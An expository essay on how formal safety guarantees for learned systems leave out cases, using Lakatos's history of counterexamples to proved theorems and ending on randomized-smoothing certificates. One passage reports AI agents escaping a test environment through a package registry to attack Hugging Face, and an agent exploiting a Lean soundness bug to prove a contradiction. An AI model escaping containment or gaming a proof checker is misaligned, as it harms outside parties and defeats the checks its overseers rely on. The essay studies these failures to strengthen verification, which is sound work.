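# Pathological cases excluded by formal safety guarantees for learned systems

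## What a formal guarantee says and where cases drop out of it

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs on a set of examples score well enough. A classifier takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. A policy, such as a drone's controller, takes a situation and returns an action. A reward model takes a piece of behaviour and returns a number that estimates how good people would judge it to be, and developers train policies to raise that number. Nobody can tell from the parameters what such a system will do on an untried input. Developers therefore test it, usually on examples drawn from a probability distribution, which is a rule for how often each kind of input turns up.

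Testing leaves the untried inputs open, and some researchers try to cover them with proofs. A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a learned system has some property for every case in a stated range, given certain assumptions. Most guarantees fit one template:

*Given assumptions A, for every x in domain D, the system f has property P.*

The standard example is an image classifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) start from a photograph $x^*$ and let $D$ contain every image that differs from it by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. They let $f(x)$ list the original label's score minus each other label's score. The guarantee is $\forall x \in D,\ f(x) \ge 0$, which means that no change of at most $\epsilon$ to the photograph makes another label score higher than the original one.

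Testing cannot establish that a system is safe in every case when there are too many cases to check. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to two steps in either direction on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the neighbourhood of a single photograph holds about $10^{2147}$ images. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) puts the problem in terms of logic, where a $\Pi_1$ statement is about every case and a $\Sigma_1$ statement is that some case exists. One failing input refutes a claim of safety, but passed tests support the claim only for the inputs tested, unless someone knows that the tests cover every case. A proof can cover every case without checking each one. To prove that a drone never touches the ceiling, an engineer looks for a set of heights and speeds in which the drone starts, which it cannot leave in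 a single control step, and in which it is always clear of the ceiling. It follows by induction on the number of steps that the drone never touches the ceiling.

A program that looks for such proofs is a verifier, and its output for a particular system or input is a certificate. When a user asks about a given photograph, the verifier can answer true, false or unknown. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the answer is true, and complete if the answer is true whenever the property holds. Each is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. The meaning of "sound" varies between fields. Smaragdakis (2016), in a talk on program analysis, noted that a sound dynamic analysis, which watches a program run, typically warns only of real bugs, whereas a sound static analysis, which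 works from the code, catches all real bugs. For verifiers of learned systems, soundness means that everything the verifier declares true is true.

A sound verifier can leave some cases undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that labels 83.54% of its 10,000 test images correctly. The verifier that went on to win the competition certified 66.04% of the images. On another 658, it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds each, so it is unknown whether those images are safe.

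A proof is about a mathematical model, but the user cares about a real system. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) therefore distinguishes abstract guarantees from operational ones. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, together with the data and other artefacts used in the design. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in a real environment. The system has the operational guarantee if the model has the abstract one and the assumptions hold for that model and system. Nearly everything that can go wrong when the proof is correct is a failure of those assumptions.

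### Five places to lose a case

An excluded case is an input, model, environment or hypothesis that the guarantee does not cover although a reader would expect it to. A guarantee can exclude cases through the domain, the probability measure, the object the proof describes, the property, or the checker. An audit can check each of these in turn.

The domain is the easiest part of a guarantee to inspect. Suppose a theorem states that a controller keeps a car in its lane from any starting position within half a metre of the centre. A car that starts further out can leave the road without contradicting the theorem. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime monitoring, and concluded that many safety and robustness guarantees hold only within a declared set of starting states. Two methods called "robust" may cover regions that do not overlap.

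Many guarantees put a probability measure on the domain, which assigns each set of inputs its share of the total, and bound only the share of inputs on which the system fails. Suppose a diagnostic classifier has a proven error rate of at most 1%, and a disease affects one patient in 200. The classifier can miss every case of that disease without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also stops applying once the patients come from a different population. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and rest on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice.

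The theorem also treats f as a function on real numbers, whereas the device runs a program that rounds. In the common double-precision format, with rounding downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ evaluates to 0 from left to right, but to 1 if the machine does the subtraction first. Szász and colleagues argue that the deployed network is therefore a different mathematical object from the one in the proof, and they show that an attacker can use the difference to hide bad behaviour.

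A proof can also cover the right system and every input but establish the wrong property. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes a hypothetical classifier that gives everything the same label. Changing an image never changes its label, so every image gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. The certificate establishes only that the label stays constant near $x^*$, so the label can still be wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an everyday example for AI agents that spend money, in which a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged no further fees.

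The program that checks a proof has bugs like any other program. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe an entry to the 2023 verification competition that reported success on every problem in one set. Its use of an external solver later turned out to be faulty. The other entrants had found no counterexample to any of those problems, so nothing in the results contradicted the claim. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen verifiers, from one case for the winner to 955 for an early prototype.

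Kang and Kim use logic to reach a similar list. They name four conditions under which an accepted proof of safety makes a deployed system safe: the verifier is sound, the theory behind it is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model fits the deployed system. The proof relies on all four without establishing any of them. Soundness and consistency concern the checker, the definitions concern the property, and the fit mainly concerns the object. Measure plays no part in their account because they define safety as a claim about every input and every number of steps. A guarantee that covers only "nearly every input" can also leave out a set of inputs with small or zero measure.

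### Stated, dropped and unwritten exclusions

Excluding cases is not in itself a flaw in a guarantee. Every theorem needs hypotheses, and the Pythagorean theorem, for example, applies only to right triangles. Kang and Kim derive from Alan Turing's 1936 work that, under mild conditions, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. A method that always gives an answer and is never wrong must therefore be limited to some programs.

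Engineers exclude cases for more practical reasons. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto in *Communications of the ACM*, observed that all realistic whole-program analysis tools known to its signatories made deliberately unsound choices. A tool for JavaScript may treat `eval`, a command that runs a piece of text as code, as if it does nothing, because allowing for everything `eval` might do would make the results too vague to use. The manifesto accepted such choices but criticised where researchers disclose them. Exclusions in guarantees for learned systems also fall into three grades according to where they are disclosed.

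At best, the condition appears in the theorem or beside it, where a user will see it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) contains a theorem that a system of language-model agents preserves its declared rules whatever the agents propose. The paper explicitly excludes badly specified rules from its scope. The system will enforce such a rule and still misbehave. A buyer may find this limit severe, but the paper discloses it.

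A worse kind of exclusion is stated in the theorem but left out of the abstract, the press release or the product page. The formulas behind a robustness certificate specify exactly which kind and size of change it covers, and Cullen and colleagues note that rotating or shifting an image is unlikely to be included. Yet researchers speak of "certified defences" and "guarantees", and a company that takes those terms literally may see no need for other protection. The manifesto described the same problem in program analysis, where caveats appear in a section on implementation and a casual reader misses them.

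The worst kind of assumption is one that is never written down. In the survey by Li and colleagues, safety was the most frequent kind of guarantee, and the safety of a car or an aircraft depends on what its sensors report. Yet assumptions about sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses presuppose accurate sensors. They note that some of the missing assumptions may sit inside broader modelling assumptions, but a user could not check them there. One paper in the collection explicitly assumed that at most $k$ measurements go missing in any window of $m$ successive measurements, and proved safety under that bound, which anyone with a log file can test.

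People who rely on a guarantee won't see an exclusion if the public claim omits it or if nobody wrote it down. Rereading the theorem is enough to recover a condition that the public claim omitted, but an unwritten condition, which is a silent assumption in the strict sense, usually comes to light through close study of the proof or through a counterexample. It can then be tempting to redefine the terms until the counterexample no longer counts, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos called monster-barring.

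### Why selection matters

Even when the excluded cases are very rare, whether leaving them out is harmless depends on how the system comes to encounter them.

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. A single random draw almost never hits a failure, and even a test on 1,000 random inputs comes back clean 99.9% of the time. Now let someone make ten million independent draws. Each draw misses with probability $1 - 10^{-6}$, so all of them miss with probability

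$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx e^{-10},$$

and the chance of at least one failure is $1 - e^{-10}$, about 99.995%. The system is the same in both cases, and so is its error rate.

Heavy use amounts to such a search even if nobody intends one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each query its own probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ queries is $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$. Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk at larger scales by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes, as they acknowledge, that test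 queries and real queries follow the same distribution. An attacker can choose queries that violate this assumption.

Random sampling is also the weakest way to search for errors. In selection, an attacker, a training run or an optimiser seeks out cases, usually with feedback from each attempt about which direction to try next. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) compares the two methods on a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. The researchers did find errors when they took ordinary points and moved them along the sphere in up to 1,000 small steps, each chosen to make the network's answer worse. On the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away from a typical point. By comparison,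 the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The same team analysed a simpler network whose errors they could work out from its coefficients. They estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$. At a billion random tests a second, the first failure would take some 3,000 years to appear, yet 325 of the network's 500 coefficients were outside the correct range and optimisation could exploit them. Data from two spheres are very different from photographs, and the search found no errors below 100 dimensions. But the experiment does distinguish how much of the domain is bad from how hard the bad part is to reach, which a statistical guarantee can easily confuse.

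If a guarantee covers every x in D and is true of the running system, no search inside D will find a violation, so the search moves to whatever the guarantee left out. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but Kang and Kim point out that those tests treated its package registry as a channel for fetching software, when it could also send requests to other machines. They argue that a safety proof based on that description would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

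The same kind of search also finds faults in proof checkers. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, repaired three soundness faults that adversarial testing by AI had uncovered. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two different proofs of a contradiction.

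## How mathematicians have answered counterexamples to proved theorems

Mathematicians found counterexamples to proved theorems long before anyone used a computer to check a proof. The best-known study of how they deal with them is the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), the first of four articles that later became a book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he wanted to show that mathematics grows by guesses and criticism, much as Karl Popper thought science does. In the articles, pupils in an imaginary classroom argue about a single theorem, and footnotes record which real mathematicians held each position.

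### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a relation between the number of its vertices (corners) $V$, edges $E$ and faces $F$:

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces. Euler tested the formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids, and admitted at first that he had no strict proof. Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave one in 1811. The teacher in the dialogue presents a version of it in three steps:

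1. *Stretching.* Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The edges may bend, but $V$ and $E$ stay the same and $F$ falls by one. It is therefore enough to show that $V - E + F = 1$ for the flat network.
2. *Triangulating.* Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so $V - E + F$ does not change.
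3. *Removing.* Take away the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes $V - E + F$. The last triangle has $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$, which completes the proof.

For the cube, the flat network has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces. Adding a diagonal to each face gives 10 triangles and 17 edges, so $8 - 17 + 10 = 1$.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought Cauchy's proof settled the matter. As late as 1890, the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières wrote that it had put the formula beyond doubt for all sorts of polyhedra. But each step of the proof relies on a lemma, a smaller claim that also has to be true. Lakatos calls an example that refutes a lemma a local counterexample, and one that refutes the theorem itself a global counterexample.

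The cube is a local counterexample to the step that removes triangles. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away one face but no edge or vertex, so $V - E + F$ drops from 1 to 0. The formula still holds for the cube, so only the proof is at fault. The teacher tries to repair it by allowing only boundary triangles to be removed. A pupil then finds an order in which the eighth removal takes away two edges but no vertex, leaving two separate triangles and a total of 2. The proof needs at least one order that keeps the total at 1. Lakatos dates the first proof that such an order exists to 1941, 130 years after Cauchy.

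### Redefining the polyhedron

Some global counterexamples were older than Cauchy's proof, and others soon followed it. In 1812–13 Simon Lhuilier described a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped cavity inside it. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals inside them. Each cube contributes 2 to V − E + F, so the total is 4.

One pupil proposes surrender, which means giving up the conjecture and starting again. This is logically correct, but it discards a formula that holds for a great many solids and a proof that explains why.

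Another pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is a "monster" and not a polyhedron. This method, called monster-barring, requires another clause in the definition of a polyhedron for each new counterexample.

| Object | $V - E + F$ | Clause that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cubes | $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$ | A polyhedron is a surface, so these are two polyhedra |
| Twin tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) sharing an edge | $6 - 11 + 8 = 3$ | Exactly two faces meet at each edge |
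| Twin tetrahedra sharing only a vertex | $7 - 12 + 8 = 3$ | A path leads from any face to any other without passing through a vertex |
| Kepler's star polyhedron, with 12 five-pointed stars as faces | $12 - 30 + 12 = -6$ | The edges of a face meet only at its vertices |
| Picture frame with jointed corners | $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$ | Through any point there is a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |
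| Cylinder | $0 - 2 + 3 = 1$ | Every edge has two vertices |

Several of these clauses come from real papers. August Ferdinand Möbius excluded the twin tetrahedra in 1865, and de Jonquières excluded the nested cubes and the picture frame in 1890. His test with planes also excludes some dented solids that satisfy Euler's formula. Lakatos wonders whether he noticed this.

At its extreme, the method makes the theorem true by definition. Ludwig Schläfli rejected Kepler's star because its $V - E + F$ was not 2, and in 1860 Richard Baltzer proposed a separate name for "non-genuine" polyhedra that break the formula. Nobody can use the formula under such a definition, because checking that a solid is a polyhedron requires counting its vertices, edges and faces, which is the work the formula was supposed to save.

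A related method, which Lakatos calls monster-adjustment, keeps the definition but changes the description of the object. Each arm of a star on Kepler's polyhedron is a triangle, and if those triangles count as the faces, the solid has 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices. This gives $32 - 90 + 60 = 2$, so the counterexample becomes an ordinary example. Both the old and new counts are correct, and the only reason to prefer the new one is that it fits the formula. In 1809 Louis Poinsot found that some star polyhedra broke the formula. By 1858 he was treating every polyhedron as if it had triangular faces, and he declared that the formula held for all polyhedra, including stars, without mentioning that he had changed his mind.

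### Withdrawing to a safe domain

Mathematicians who use exception-barring accept that the counterexample is real and restrict the theorem to a domain they think is safe, without finding which step of the proof failed. A list of known exceptions gives no reason to believe that it is complete. Lhuilier, for example, listed polyhedra with cavities, with tunnels, and with ring-shaped faces as exceptions. Joseph Gergonne, who edited his paper, wrote that these seemed to be the only possible ones. About twenty years later, Johann Hessel found the twin tetrahedra, which have none of the three features.

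A bolder form of the method restricts the theorem to cases far from any known counterexample. Adrien-Marie Legendre stated the formula for polyhedra in general, then added in small print that he would consider only convex ones, which have no dents, holes or cavities. The formula is true for convex solids with flat faces, but convexity has little to do with why. A cube with a pyramid-shaped roof has 9 vertices, 16 edges and 9 faces. Pushing the roof inwards to make a dent of the same shape leaves a solid that is no longer convex, but the three numbers are the same and Cauchy's proof still works. Legendre's restriction makes the theorem safe, but it excludes many solids for which the theorem is true, and readers would wrongly conclude that dents make the formula fail.

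### Going back to the proof

Lakatos prefers lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and adding that step to the theorem as a condition. The picture frame breaks the stretching step, because a frame that has lost a face still has a hole through it and cannot lie flat without tearing. The teacher therefore restricts the theorem to "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat after losing a face. This condition also excludes the nested cubes, the twin tetrahedra and Kepler's star, although nobody designed it for them.

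A pupil immediately finds an exception to the new theorem: a small cube sitting in the middle of the top of a large one. This polyhedron is simple, as the theorem requires, but $16 - 24 + 11 = 3$ instead of 2. The triangulating step fails because the top of the large cube is now a square ring around the small one, and a line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge adds an edge without cutting the face in two. The teacher adds the condition that any diagonal must cut its face into two pieces, which Lakatos calls being simply connected. One pupil had expected a restriction to triangular faces, which would have excluded even the ordinary cube. The condition found by reading the proof closely is weaker, which makes the theorem stronger.

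The cylinder is harder to deal with because it meets both conditions as the class stated them. If the bottom is removed, the rest can lie flat. The cylinder has no vertices and therefore no diagonals, so the claim that every diagonal cuts its face in two is vacuously true. Yet the total is 1. When a global counterexample refutes none of the stated lemmas, the proof must contain a hidden lemma, which is a step it uses without stating. This proof contains two. It assumes that removing any face leaves the network in one piece, but removing the cylinder's curved side leaves two separate discs. It also assumes that diagonals can divide any face into triangles, but the cylinder has no diagonals.

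One pupil protests that everyone had understood these assumptions all along. Another replies that nobody could have imagined them failing before the cylinder appeared, and that saying otherwise rewrites history. Lakatos's rule is to state the lemma as a condition of the theorem instead of claiming that it was always there. The lemma must also come from the proof. Requiring polyhedra to have at least 17 edges would exclude the cylinder, but it would also exclude the cube, and it has nothing to do with Cauchy's argument.

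Different proofs of the same theorem can cover different cases, so someone who knows only that mathematicians have proved Euler's formula does not know which solids the proof covers. Gergonne's proof works for polyhedra with a face through which the whole interior is visible. Legendre's needs an interior point from which the faces project onto a sphere without overlapping. Cauchy's covers badly dented solids that the other two do not.

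The class also finds a way to explain some exceptions instead of excluding them. Start with two ordinary polyhedra, whose totals add up to 4, and glue them together along a matching face. The two glued faces disappear, and the vertices and edges around them merge in equal numbers, so the total is 2 again. Glue them at two separate places and four faces disappear, which leaves 0, and the resulting solid has a tunnel like the picture frame. Each further tunnel subtracts another 2. Erasing an edge without merging two faces, which is how a ring-shaped face arises, adds 1. For solids built in this way, with $t$ tunnels and $r$ faces that each have one hole,

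$$V - E + F = 2 - 2t + r.$$

The formula gives 0 for the frame with jointed corners and 3 for the small cube on the large one. It also accounts for a case that had puzzled Lhuilier and Hessel, the frame without joints at its corners. The front and back of this frame are each a single ring, and $16 - 24 + 10 = 2$. Lhuilier's list would have excluded it for both its tunnel and its ring-shaped faces, even though it satisfies Euler's formula.

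### Cauchy's theorem on continuous sums

Counterexamples to proved theorems were not limited to polyhedra, which had no settled definition. The next example comes from calculus, and the proof was again Cauchy's. A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in its output, so that its graph has no jumps. In an 1821 textbook, Cauchy stated that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is also continuous.

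To prove this, split the total $s(x)$ into the sum of the first $n$ functions, $s_n(x)$, and the remainder, $r_n(x)$. If $x$ changes by a small amount $h$, the total changes by

$$s(x+h) - s(x) = [\,s_n(x+h) - s_n(x)\,] + r_n(x+h) - r_n(x).$$

Since the series converges, both remainders are small when $n$ is large. The bracket is small when $h$ is small, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The total therefore changes only slightly.

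In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

$$\sin x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x - \cdots$$

This is a Fourier series, a sum of waves like those Joseph Fourier had used to study heat. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ it adds up to $x/2$, so it approaches $\pi/2$ as $x$ approaches $\pi$. But at $\pi$ itself every term is zero, so the sum jumps to zero even though each wave is smooth.

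According to *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Currie, 1979), Abel recommended stating such theorems only for functions that can be written as power series, which are sums of multiples of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on. This approach, called exception-barring, avoided the exceptions but also excluded many functions for which the theorems hold. Abel explained that few exceptions had turned up because mathematicians had worked mostly with power series.

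In 1847, Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found the hidden lemma in Cauchy's proof. The proof needs a single value of $n$ that makes the remainder after $n$ terms small both at $x$ and at every nearby $x + h$. Convergence at each point separately does not guarantee such a value, because how large $n$ has to be can depend on the point. In Abel's series, for example, the remainder at $\pi - 1/n$ is about 0.62, however large $n$ becomes. The remainder at any fixed point tends to zero as $n$ grows, but no single $n$ makes it small at all the points near $\pi$.

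The missing condition is now called uniform convergence. Ordinary convergence means that for every point $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is an $N$ such that $|r_n(x)| < \epsilon$ whenever $n \ge N$. Uniform convergence means that for every $\epsilon > 0$ a single $N$ works for every $x$. With this condition the proof succeeds, because we can choose $n$ so that each remainder is below $\epsilon/3$ everywhere, then choose $h$ small enough to bring the bracket below $\epsilon/3$ too. Lakatos credits Seidel with first stating the rule that a counterexample should lead to a new condition drawn from the proof.

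A condition taken from a proof shows where that proof works, but the conclusion may still be true elsewhere. Currie's account goes too far in suggesting that the theorem holds for exactly the series that meet the new condition. Suppose that the sum of the first $n$ terms is $x^n(1 - x^n)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. This tends to 0 at every point, so the total is continuous, but each sum reaches 1/4 somewhere, so the convergence is not uniform.

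Historians disagree about whether Cauchy made a mistake. In 1853 he revisited the theorem and said it held if the series "always" converged. He showed that a series closely related to Abel's fails this test at the point $x = 1/n$, which moves as $n$ grows. On the usual reading, he was correcting an error by requiring uniform convergence, though he did not name it. On another reading, he had always meant the series to converge at points infinitely close to one another as well as at ordinary points. Abel's series does not, so on this reading it was never a counterexample. Abraham Robinson's rigorous theory of infinitely small numbers, developed in the 1960s, made it possible to state this second reading precisely, and Lakatos defended the reading in an essay published posthumously in 1978.

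Cauchy's textbook gives the second reading little support, since it describes an infinitely small quantity as a variable that tends to zero and never sets out the larger system of numbers that the reading requires. Still, his wording leaves some doubt about which points the condition covers. The 1853 revision repaired the theorem if "converges" had its ordinary meaning in 1821; otherwise, it clarified the theorem. A definition stating whether $N$ may depend on $x$ would have prevented the dispute.

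### Functions with no slope anywhere

Some mathematicians objected that counterexamples were freaks. Their best-known targets were continuous functions that have no slope at any point. A graph can lack a slope at one point, as a V does at its tip. Early nineteenth-century mathematicians generally expected such points to be isolated, and many textbooks repeated an 1806 argument by André-Marie Ampère as proof that they were.

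In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a counterexample:

$$W(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} a^n \cos(b^n \pi x),$$

where $0 < a < 1$, $b$ is an odd whole number and $ab > 1 + \tfrac{3\pi}{2}$. The values $a = 1/2$ and $b = 13$ will do. Each wave is then half as tall as the one before, so the series converges uniformly and, by the repaired version of Cauchy's theorem, $W$ is continuous. But each wave is also 6.5 times as steep as the one before. Weierstrass proved that, as a result, the graph has no slope at any point, however closely one zooms in.

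Lakatos quotes the reactions in his footnotes. Charles Hermite wrote to a colleague in 1893 that he turned away with "a shudder of horror" from this "lamentable plague" of functions. Henri Poincaré complained in 1908 that people had once invented functions for a practical purpose, but now did so only to show that their fathers had reasoned badly. He compared the results to a museum of monsters. He was complaining partly about teaching, since he did not want beginners to start with such functions. He also conceded that, logically, the strange functions were the most general and the familiar functions were special cases.

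In 1931 Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz, in separate papers, made that concession precise by proving that a typical continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has no slope anywhere. The definition of "typical" depends on a distance between functions, which here is the largest vertical gap between their graphs. A set of functions is nowhere dense if every ball in this space contains a smaller ball that misses the set entirely, and it is meagre if it is the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets. A theorem that goes back to René Baire shows that a meagre set can never fill this space, or even one ball in it. Mathematicians therefore treat meagre sets as negligible and call a property typical if the functions without it form a meagre set.

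The proof is short. For each whole number $n$, let $E_n$ be the set of continuous functions $f$ for which there is some point $x$ with

$$|f(y) - f(x)| \le n\,|y - x| \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Any function that has a slope at even one point belongs to some $E_n$, because the lines from that point to the rest of its graph cannot be arbitrarily steep. To show that each $E_n$ is nowhere dense, we start with any continuous function, replace it with a nearby one made of straight segments, and add a sawtooth with tiny but extremely steep teeth. The graph hardly moves, but it is now too steep everywhere to belong to $E_n$. Since the limit of functions in $E_n$ is also in $E_n$, some small ball around the new function contains no function in $E_n$. The functions with a slope somewhere therefore lie in the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets.

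A set can be typical in this sense and still have probability zero, but here the two standards agree. In Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of a particle jostled at random, the path is continuous and, with probability one, has no slope at any time. By both standards, nearly all continuous functions are of the kind Hermite called a plague. Mathematicians had rarely met such functions because they worked with the ones that convenient formulas produce, just as they had mostly studied convex polyhedra. Calling an example pathological may therefore reflect how people had been choosing their examples, and is no evidence that such cases are rare.

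### Objections to Lakatos

*Kneebone and Lakatos*, by Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg, points out that the British logician G. T. Kneebone described mathematics as a process of argument and correction before Lakatos did, in two forgotten articles of 1955 and 1957. A more serious complaint is that Lakatos's history is inaccurate. The pupils in his dialogue suspect all three of Cauchy's lemmas before they have seen any global counterexample, whereas real mathematicians took decades to examine the proof this way. One pupil, Pi, claims that early students of polyhedra had only simple ones in mind. Lakatos admits in a footnote that this is false, since Kepler had described his star polyhedra in 1619. He adds that this should not worry anyone, because real history is often "a caricature of its rational reconstructions".

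Currie defends the dialogue by separating its two purposes. Lakatos uses it to teach a set of rules, so it makes sense to go from simple cases to complicated ones, whatever their historical order. He also uses it to argue that mathematicians have followed such rules, and the footnotes provide the evidence for that. But Currie thinks Lakatos relied too much on history and should have defended the rules on their merits. This seems right, because lemma-incorporation is better than a list of exceptions in that it identifies what went wrong, which would be true even if Seidel had never used it.

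Critics also doubt how much of mathematics the method describes. The logician Solomon Feferman argued in 1978 that it captures only part of how mathematics develops and neglects the logical structure of the finished product. A field with agreed axioms and exact definitions leaves little room for dispute about what counts as a polyhedron. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a post on a mathematics blog, objected that the method does not adequately describe recent discussions of how to generalise the notion of a smooth space. The participants were looking for a good concept rather than repairing a refuted theorem.

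The teacher in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* concedes that proofs improve theorems mainly in young, growing theories, and that in mature ones the theorem may be just what people set out to prove. The theory of guarantees for learned systems is young in this sense, since researchers are still arguing over what "robust" or "safe" should mean. Even with axioms and computer-checked proofs, someone has to decide whether the definitions describe the intended objects.

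Another objection is that anyone can refute any theorem by stretching its terms far enough. Currie imagines someone who insists on treating continuous functions as polyhedra and asks how many edges they have. There ought to be a difference between instructive stretches and merely annoying ones, but Currie doubts that any general rule can separate them. He suggests that a good stretch leads to interesting new conjectures, but admits that this is "hardly a satisfactory answer". When people rely on a theorem in practice, they can apply a more definite test by asking whether the disputed object can occur where they use the theorem.

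Restricting a definition can also be good mathematics. Mathematicians agree to exclude 1 from the primes, although it has no divisors except itself, because otherwise 6 would be both $2 \times 3$ and $1 \times 2 \times 3$, and no number would have a unique factorisation into primes. Pi makes a similar case for Delta, the monster-barring pupil, arguing that the critics had stretched the word "polyhedron" to cover objects Euler never had in mind, and that Delta was only defending its original meaning. Beta, who had favoured exception-barring, replies that if everyone had kept to that meaning, nobody would have learned which properties of a solid matter. Bağçe and Başkent open *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* with a remark by the mathematician Henri Lebesgue that the first important ideas of topology, the study of shape without regard to size or bending, came from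 work on polyhedra.

The nested cubes show how a restriction introduced to save a theorem can later be justified on other grounds. When de Jonquières counted them as two polyhedra in 1890, he had little reason to do so except to rescue Euler's formula. But Cauchy's proof deals only with the surface of a solid, and once mathematicians had developed a general theory of surfaces, they had a separate reason to treat the inner and outer cubes individually. Under the new definition, the formula gives 2 for each surface, and adding the two gives 4 for the hollow cube.

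## Certified robustness and the inputs outside the certificate

Researchers have known since 2013 that a person who can study an image classifier can usually change a photograph so slightly that it looks the same, yet the classifier labels it differently. The changed photograph is called an adversarial example. To find one, an attacker works out which small change to the pixels most raises the score of a wrong label, makes that change, and repeats. Developers tried many heuristic defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of them, so researchers looked for proofs that no attack up to a certain size can succeed.

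Such a proof needs a measure of how large a change to an image is. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the image's pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A norm reduces $\delta$ to a single number. The $\ell_2$ norm is the usual distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of values that change. The images within a radius $r$ of the original form a norm ball. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 allows an attacker to turn one value from black to white, or to change a thousand values by about 8 steps each on the usual 0-255 scale. A threat model states which changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows.

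### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify a network of any size without looking inside it. Two earlier groups had proved weaker bounds for the same method. It starts with an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

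$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value.

Suppose $f$ gives the label "cat" to at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. An attacker now moves the image by $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof asks how far the share of "cat" could fall for any $f$ whatsoever. In the worst case, $f$ divides the space of images by a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with "cat" on the side that the cloud is leaving. The share then falls to

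$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This is more than half, so "cat" still wins the vote, whenever $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. An attacker who moves the image by 1 can't reduce the share of "cat" below 63%, and must move it by at least 1.16 to reach 50%.

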